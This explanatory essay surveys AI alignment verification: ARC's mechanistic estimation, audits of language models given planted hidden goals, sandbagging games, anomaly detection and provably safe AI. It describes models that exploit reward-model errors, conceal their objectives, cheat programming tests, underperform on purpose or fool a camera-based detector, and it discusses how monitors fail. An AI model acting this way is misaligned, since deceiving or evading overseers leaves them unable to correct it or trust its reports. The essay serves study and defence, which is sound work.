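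The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has too many regions for a satisfying case-by-case explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to group similar regions. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it was about the previous one.

ARC has not yet succeeded with the third network, which has 16 units and 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its units do. Some of these compute the largest number so far, leaving out one recent number. This helps to find the second-largest number, since leaving out the 9 in the list 3, 9, 5 gives 5. The researchers used the idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, most of the other 11 units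 in the trained network have many connections and no clear role, and the approximations for the first five produce errors that nobody has accounted for. ARC can therefore explain a way to do the task, but it can't predict from the weights how often the trained network succeeds.

ARC challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said it would consider success a major breakthrough. The challenge requires deducing the accuracy from the weights. Readers have since explained more of the network, partly by watching its activity, but nobody appears to have met the challenge. In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning structure found in a network into advice for an estimator. He added that continued failure with simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

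### Success with random networks

ARC has done much better with networks that have not been trained. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which ARC published in May 2026, is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers like the ones in the aircraft networks. The weights are random, and the inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The task is to estimate the average output without running the network.

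This takes a single line of arithmetic for one unit. Suppose a unit multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and applies ReLU to the sum. The sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

Later layers are harder to predict because their units share inputs and so are correlated. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, calculates the averages, variances and correlations in each layer from those in the layer before. With more compute, it also calculates how three or more units vary together.

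If a layer has n units, sampling by running the network N times takes about N × n² operations. ARC's method reaches a similar error with about N × n, which is n times fewer. For any fixed depth, it is guaranteed to beat sampling once the layers are wide enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC had not optimised the code for its hardware.

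The result for rare events is more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as N runs of the network, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. Sampling is almost useless for events that rare. ARC also showed that a small network can be trained on the estimates themselves, though this worked no better than ordinary training.

A public contest has shown that depth is a serious weakness. In the first phase, contestants had to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant, jamesrahenry, found that the depth at which sampling overtakes formulas rises from about 24 layers at a width of 64 to more than 48 at a width of 1,024. For the second phase, which closed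 in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

The method starts from bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, which works when the weights are random. But training can make a few complicated relationships among many units more important than all the simple ones. ARC therefore wants an explanation that lists which relationships to track and changes a little with every training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as the inductive step. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the last set of weights is trained, but it has no general method for updating the explanation after a training step.

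### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who proposed the encrypted box for an unfriendly AI in 2010, returned to lead ARC in the summer of 2026. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Developers penalise bad behaviour when they detect it, which could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid being caught. If existing methods fail, he expects people to have months or years to find another approach, but little attention to spare for it. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

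The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. When simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm succeeds far more often than expected, researchers have almost always been able to find out why. A language model's success rate on random maths problems is just as definite a result, but at present we can measure it without being able to explain it. Christiano sees no difference in principle between this case and the others, and thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

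His second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. When mathematicians have discovered surprising facts by hand, they have usually managed to explain them by hand too. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, now produces much more complex behaviour, and Christiano hopes that it can also produce the explanations. He thinks the chance of this is below 50%.

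Overall, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are personal judgments, and the work so far does little to test them. Random networks contain no learned structure, so they provide almost no evidence about the second bet, and the 432-parameter network is evidence against it. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

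Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

### What an explanation might leave out

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that the explanations can be found. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the names occurred together in its training text. Nothing in the network explains why they belong together, so an explanation has to take some facts as given. But if it may also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, the explanation won't reveal whether a model behaves well only as part of a plan.

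An explanation can also fail by taking too little as given. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search for deeper explanations might use its whole budget finding that connection and never explain why the model behaves well.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. It now aims to explain everything that depends only on computation, and to take as given only facts about the data. ARC once thought it might have to accept the value of a queen in chess without explanation. It now wants to deduce from the rules and the players' programs how much losing a queen lowers the chance of winning. ARC also wants the facts it takes as given to be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so allowing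 only simple facts would rule it out.

The former ARC researcher also worried about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims to avoid correction. An honest model and a scheming one might do equally well in training, so an explanation of why the model does well could be very accurate without mentioning the scheme. Christiano answers that the explanation has to cover all the structure the network has learned, not just the parts that answer one question. A scheming model needs computation for planning and for recognising tests, so the explanation would have to cover that too.

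This is a good answer if ARC can explain whole networks. But a partial explanation offers much less protection, because the unexplained part could contain the scheme. ARC can't yet explain 432 weights, and it would have to explain billions or more for a large language model.

### The detector carries the specification

Another critic argues that whether an AI is aligned isn't a fact about its computation, because the same computation could be aligned in one setting and misaligned in another. For example, an assistant that follows an instruction literally may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on what the person wanted and knew. A complete explanation of the weights would not show which differences between computations matter to people. The critic accepts that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system accessed forbidden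 data.

In ARC's scheme, a separate program, the catastrophe detector, makes those judgments. ARC analyses the model and the detector together, so it doesn't need to find a definition of harm inside the model. This answers the objection for any catastrophe that the detector recognises. But the detector then defines what counts as a catastrophe, so the estimate of P is only as meaningful as the detector is accurate.

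ARC suggests building the detector from several language models that carefully investigate each output. These models could be weaker than the model they inspect if they had much more time, but they would then be too slow to check every output in real use. A smarter model might still fool them. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether the detector gave its verdict for the usual reason.

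Imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, with a detector that watches through cameras. The cameras normally show the diamond because it is there. If the AI puts a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera, the detector still returns 0, but for an unusual reason. A second program, A, returns 1 in such cases, and training minimises E[max(C(M(x)), A(x))] instead of P:

| What happens | Detector C | Anomaly check A | Penalty |
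|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the cameras show it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief takes the diamond and the cameras show an empty stand | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI puts a photograph in front of the camera | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This method would require training cases in which the cameras show the diamond because it is there, and a detector that the AI can fool only by deliberately trying to. People would not have to define "the diamond is safe". Harmless changes could still cause false alarms. For example, if the owner moves the diamond to a new stand, the cameras still show it, but for a slightly unusual reason.

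Winer says that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, that he can't explain how it would work, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models do well in training. He thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is the question of what to align an AI to. The answer he finds most plausible is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgment. The AI must not win approval by influencing that judgment, so the specification would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test ways of doing this.

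## Looking for a planted goal in a language model

ARC wants to account for everything a network has learned, but can't yet do this for one with 432 weights. Auditors of large language models can only look for signs of a bad goal with the tools they have, and they can't tell how many bad goals they miss. To measure that number, researchers have planted goals or habits in models and asked other people, or AIs, to find them.

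### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known of these experiments is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others, mostly at Anthropic. They gave a model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, so an answer can score well without being good.

Marks and his co-authors first taught the model about such mistakes, using invented documents that presented them as research findings. One supposed finding was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of the mistakes and to hide its objective from anyone who asked. Afterwards it also exploited mistakes it had read about but never practised exploiting. This is a good reason to say that it had a goal, because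 "it does whatever it thinks reward models like" would predict the new exploits, and a list of the practised ones wouldn't.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth had only regular API access, so it could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer would. It failed, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a research digest on the forum LessWrong. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts meant to make the model reveal its objective, and examining its features with a sparse autoencoder.

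We can't tell from this result how much the features contributed, because the winning teams had both the weights and the data and the losing team had neither. Marks and his co-authors later compared eight techniques, this time already knowing the planted goal. Data analysis and feature analysis worked best, although keyword searches of the data helped only people who knew what to look for.

The training data was also unusually revealing because the invented documents described the mistakes that the model was exploiting. If a goal emerged by accident from a huge and varied body of text, the text would probably not include documents like these, so searching the data should be much less useful for a real model.

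One promising technique, which needed neither features nor training data, was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to hide its planted goal when it wrote as the assistant, but when it wrote as the user, it played a character who had the same knowledge and no reason to hide it.

### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

A game with one model and four teams can't rank the tools, and human auditors can't play again once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator and 56 models, all made from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

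The researchers planted each behaviour by training a model either on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. In the milder method, they trained a model to imitate answers that kept the behaviour secret. In the stricter one, they also penalised answers that revealed it. They made a model for every combination of the fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two hiding methods, for a total of 56.

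The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator did 16 runs with each tool on every model, and could also use ordinary chat in every run.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
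| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automatic auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool is the only white-box tool in this table. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five white-box tools, and the tools' average benefit depended on how the target model had learned its behaviour and how it had learned to hide that behaviour.

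| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average change from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stricter | 3.8 points lower |

On the models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than ordinary chat.

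White-box tools solved some cases. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs. It showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. However, two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15.

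Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped find it. When the investigator had these models write the user's next message, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator found the behaviour this way in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

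The investigator often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. One of its features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool hindered the investigator by leading models to admit to faults they didn't have, which it then wasted time on.

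A better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, might learn more from the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful preparation of a tool's output may matter less as investigators improve. Their success rates are generous in other respects, because ten guesses are a lot for only 14 behaviours, even though the investigator doesn't have the list. Every model in the test had a behaviour to find, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

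Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model briefly on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activity, but a goal that developed over the whole of training could be spread much more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar tests to evaluate interpretability tools, and leaves open whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

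Such tests are arguably unfair to white-box tools. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than goes into the manner of a model built for an experiment. One reader of a 2025 post on interpretability suggested that this might make a commercial model's words a worse guide to its aims, relative to its internals, than an experimental model's words are. If so, the black-box tools' lead in AuditBench could shrink or disappear in a real audit. Nobody can check this yet, because nobody has a commercial model with a known hidden goal.

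### Hidden abilities and translated activations

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a hidden ability instead of a hidden goal. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared ten models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging and which were simply weak. Neither black-box tests nor simple methods of reading the models' internals could consistently tell them apart.

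Sparse autoencoders and classifiers trained on activations looked more promising once the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that those tools would have won the game. An analyst who already knows the answer can try many features and stop at one that separates the sandbagging models from the others. The researchers also warn that ten models and a single team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate.

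A newer kind of tool translates activations directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts with two copies of the model under study. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

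That training doesn't require the description to be true. In principle, the two copies could learn a private code in which "the user is a nurse" means something else, and still rebuild the activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings with other methods. But the descriptions have no proved limit on their error, unlike the single layers that Ladner and Althoff certified.

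Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. In an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model, investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. This provides some of the evidence missing from the 2025 game, because nobody in that game had to rely on the model's internals alone.

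### Goals inside small game-playing networks

In these audits, investigators use a feature or a translated activation as a clue, which they usually confirm by talking to the model. They don't locate the part of the network that holds the goal. Researchers have come closer to doing so in small networks that play games.

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and others studied a real version of the maze network, which moves a mouse. They found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. They could make the mouse head for a place where there was no cheese by changing the activations in these channels, but their control was only partial because the same information also existed elsewhere in the network. They concluded that the network had several goals, including reaching the cheese and reaching the top right corner, and that the maze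 determined which one it followed.

Thomas Bush and others (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. Nobody had programmed the network to search ahead, but they could use simple classifiers to predict from its activations, square by square, where it would move and which way it would push the boxes. Together, the predictions formed a plan several moves long, and the plan improved when the network had extra computing steps before its first move. When they wrote a different plan into the activations, the network often carried it out.

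Altering activations gives stronger evidence than finding a feature that appears alongside a behaviour, because it shows that the network uses the information. It still doesn't reveal the network's goal. The eleven channels record where the cheese is, but a network that avoided cheese would need the same record. Only the mouse's movements show that it goes towards the cheese. Similarly, a Sokoban plan shows what the network will do next, but we recognise the plan's purpose because we know the rules of the game.

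The researchers also began with a short list of candidate goals. A maze contains cheese, corners and walls, and a Sokoban level contains boxes and targets, but a language model could have a goal about almost anything people write about.

### Whether a scan could give a guarantee

In April 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses an MRI before and after treatment.

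Amodei's main reason for looking inside models is that their behaviour is poor evidence about deception. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You may learn something from the answer, but you can't rely on it. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan within five to ten years, but feared that powerful AI would arrive first. At the time, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might have a billion concepts, in which case the researchers had found at most 3%.

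Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. He still finds the reasoning attractive, since a deceptive AI can say whatever we want to hear but would have more trouble faking its thoughts. He objects that people who reason this way see the flaws of black-box tests clearly but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. He points out that the tools introduce errors, and that a search that finds no deception doesn't prove there is none.

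An audit that finds nothing can be far from proof that a model has no hidden goal, as the success rates from AuditBench show. Suppose that, before an audit, we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Suppose also that the audit finds 58% of hidden goals and, as an assumption in its favor, never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to 0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9), or about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, on which the tools averaged 22%, it falls only to about 8%. To lower the chance from 10% to 0.1%, an audit would have to find about 99% of hidden goals. When Nanda talks about high reliability, he suggests a similar standard, a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

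To get around the problem, one reader proposed that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception it contained. Another replied that existing explanations cover no more than 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda added that the understood part could still contain something bad, because a feature may not quite match its label and harmless-looking parts can combine in unexpected ways.

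If developers use a detector in training as well as in audits, the model may learn to evade it. In experiments with lie detectors, this kind of training produced honest models under some conditions and evasive ones under others. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector was accurate or when training kept them close to their original behaviour. Cryptographic work also shows that inspection cannot always detect a planted behaviour.

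Nanda wants developers to keep using interpretability and combine it with black-box methods, because the two may fail in different cases. As with the several checkers proposed for Hal's proofs, combining them helps much less if their failures aren't independent. In AuditBench, the models trained more strictly not to confess were harder to audit with either kind of method.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Amodei asks for a scan that finds most problems, and Nanda doubts that any method will find nearly all of them. A scan could meet Amodei's standard and still leave a risk that nobody should accept from a very powerful AI. The tests so far support Nanda's doubts about guarantees. They are weaker evidence about what interpretability might achieve once AI does most of the research, which Nanda says he can't predict.

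### What developers rely on now

Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain models fully to work that produces useful results within 18 months. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, but that translating its activity into text was proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

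Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment.

Lindsey argues that black-box monitoring is getting worse. One of Nanda's favourite black-box methods was reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators also want to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action. Developers therefore need white-box tools more than they did in 2025, although they expect less complete explanations from them. Barez and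 colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural methods miss.

A developer's formal case for safety shows how much weight such evidence carries. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates it very unlikely that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four narrower claims:

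- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability tools and behavioural tests can both contribute directly to the last of these. All four are judgments of probability, not proofs about a model's structure. Anthropic also argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that its monitoring would probably prevent many kinds of catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that the models might suspect tests more often than it believes and might have stronger hidden abilities.

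The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. However, they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

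The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the current assurance comes mainly from what the models can't do, so it will weaken as the models improve unless better evidence about their goals replaces it.

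### What the auditors knew beforehand

The auditors all worked without a definition of a good goal. In Anthropic's game they needed to know what people want from an assistant, which is roughly that it should try to help the user. That is enough to see what is wrong with a model that puts chocolate in a recipe to get a higher score from a scoring program. Recognising a bad goal from a description is far easier than writing a specification that excludes every bad goal, so audits can begin without solving the problem of friendliness.

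The experimenters also decided what counted as a correct answer. In AuditBench, a language model compared the investigator's guesses with the planted behaviour and marked them right or wrong. Llama 3.3 also had faults of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues hadn't removed, and an investigator that reported one of these scored nothing, even though the fault was real. Auditors of a commercial model have no known answer to compare with, so they have to decide for themselves which of the model's oddities matter.

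It is hard to decide whether some of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench are faults. One group of models cares strongly about animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. AuditBench counts this as a concerning behaviour, but many people would approve of it, and others would approve as long as the model was open about it. The investigator detected it easily, in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but deciding whether it is a fault requires a view on what an assistant owes its user and what it owes animals.

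Concealment is easier to judge than whether a goal is good. If a model denies having a goal that it plainly acts on, an auditor can report the contradiction. But this test only catches goals that a model doesn't admit to. A model would pass if it openly pursued a harmful goal that its developers had mistaken for a good one.

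## Guaranteed safe AI and proofs about effects in the world

Auditors of language models look for goals that nobody can yet read reliably. Some researchers instead want to let an AI act only when there is a proof that the action's effects on the world would be safe. This wouldn't require reading the AI's goals. Whether it wanted to cause harm would matter much less, because harmful actions would fail the check.

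### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that neural networks are uniquely good at learning but have no special advantage afterwards. Adjusting weights step by step is far easier than searching through all possible Python programs. Once training is over, the network is just one way of running a calculation, and they think ordinary software could run it about as efficiently. They divide the work into four steps:

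1. A neural network learns how to do a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification for the software.
3. An AI writes ordinary code for the task, either directly or by extracting the algorithm from the trained network.
4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification.

Engineers would then deploy the code and discard the network. In the full version of the plan, computer chips would run only programs that have a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would also need one to act. The proofs could be far too long for people to read, but a checker for one standard proof language takes only 300 lines of Python.

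Extraction is easier here than in the work on certified circuits and compact proofs. Those theorems were about the network, so the explanation had to match it closely. Tegmark and Omohundro only need code that meets the specification, and a proof about that code is just as good even if the network worked differently from the code.

They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But the axioms may allow situations that can't happen in reality. For example, if the axioms for a water tank leave out the size of its inlet pipe, they allow a flood that the real pipe could never deliver. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find.

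### Turning small networks into Python

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao et al., 2024) tested the extraction step on 62 simple tasks with lists of numbers. It used recurrent networks, which go through a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The paper's system, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes in testing. It then simplifies that network's weights and looks for a pattern in the hidden states.

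Some networks store whole numbers in a disguised form. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5. The states therefore fit the formula 1.5k + 0.2, with k equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. In the network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of two bits. MIPS then searched for the simplest formulas linking the bits. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, it found

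output = b ⊕ c ⊕ d
next carry = 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and 0 otherwise

This is the column addition taught in schools, applied to binary digits. Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including untested ones.

MIPS produced a fully accurate Python program for 32 of the 62 tasks. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of each task and had three attempts, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. The researchers had dropped any task that no network learned perfectly, so the score measures extraction alone. Some extractions failed because the hidden states were too noisy, and others because the network stored information in continuous quantities, as it did when finding the most frequent digit in a list. MIPS also failed to extract a program for finding the largest number so far.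 The networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in the hidden state and often just one.

Researchers have since tried transformers. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, often recovered short, readable programs from small transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, but had no success with transformers that failed on longer inputs. They accepted a program if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs, which is enough for understanding the network but too loose for proving things about it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing some attention parts of a GPT-2-sized model with programs, then verifying one small circuit, which closes quotation marks, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

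These results are far from extracting what a large language model knows, and ARC still can't fully explain a network with 432 weights. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger fraction of their knowledge into code. In 2023, he and Omohundro worried that an AI might need at least human-level intelligence to do this, in which case the method could arrive too late.

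*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, questions whether human-readable software will ever match machine learning at what it does best, such as recognising people in photographs. That is also one of the tasks for which nobody can write a full specification, so even a perfect extraction would leave the verifier with nothing to check the code against.

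### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a three-part scheme that can keep the neural network. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI's outputs meet the specification if the world model is right, or proves a limit on the chance that they don't.

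A world model makes it possible to prove that a tank doesn't overflow. Without one, we can only prove things about outputs, such as that a controller sends the command "close the valve". The proof doesn't require understanding how the AI works. Dalrymple and colleagues think an understandable model of the world may often be easier to build than an understandable AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than the strategy of a strong player.

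They rank ways of building each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Causal models from machine learning, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
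| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internals |
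| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A proved limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The levels don't correspond across columns. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, but they don't require the highest level of specification, which would come close to defining friendliness.

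People are too complicated for a world model to predict in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead allow a range of human behaviour, with a proof that holds for everything in that range.

### A water tank

Suppose a neural network controls the supply to a town's water tank. Once a minute it reads the level h, in centimetres, and chooses how many centimetres of water to add:

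inflow = ReLU(90 − h) / 10

At a level of 50 it adds 4 cm, and from 90 upwards it adds nothing. The tank overflows above 100 cm. The world model and specification could be:

- **World model:** Each minute the level rises by the inflow and falls by whatever the town uses, which can be any amount the tank holds. The valve obeys the controller, except that each minute it has at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking open.
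- **Specification:** If a day starts with the level between 0 and 100 cm, the chance of an overflow during that day is at most 0.2%.

The network has one ReLU, so the verifier has two cases to check. Below 90 cm, the network adds a tenth of the distance to 90, which can't fill the tank. From 90 to 100 cm, it adds nothing. The tank can therefore overflow only if the valve sticks. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the chance of an overflow in a day is at most 1,440 in a million, or 0.144%, and the controller meets the specification. The proof holds regardless of why the network outputs these amounts.

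But the model might be wrong. For instance, rain could pour in through a broken roof. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a simple bound. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, something proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is one in a million, the bound is 99.86% for a day and 59% for a year. Even for a day, the risks of a wrong model and a stuck valve add up to about 0.29%, which is more than the specification allows.

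Engineers can't derive ε from a proof, so they would have to estimate it from experience with real tanks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting each guarantee to a short period. Another program would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch control to a simple backup system if the two differed.

The specification is also incomplete. A controller that never added any water would meet it, and the town would run dry.

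### What the model leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that no physical machine has a proof of the kind proposed. The engineers of NASA's Perseverance rover used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

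Defenders of the proposal point out that engineers design bridges with approximate models, yet the world's millions of bridges very rarely fall down. An AI that designed a bridge could at least prove that it had followed the engineers' rules. One critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could obey every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. This is a serious problem for a method meant to control AIs that may be hostile. Christiano's boxed AI could exploit a flawed definition of friendliness in the same way.

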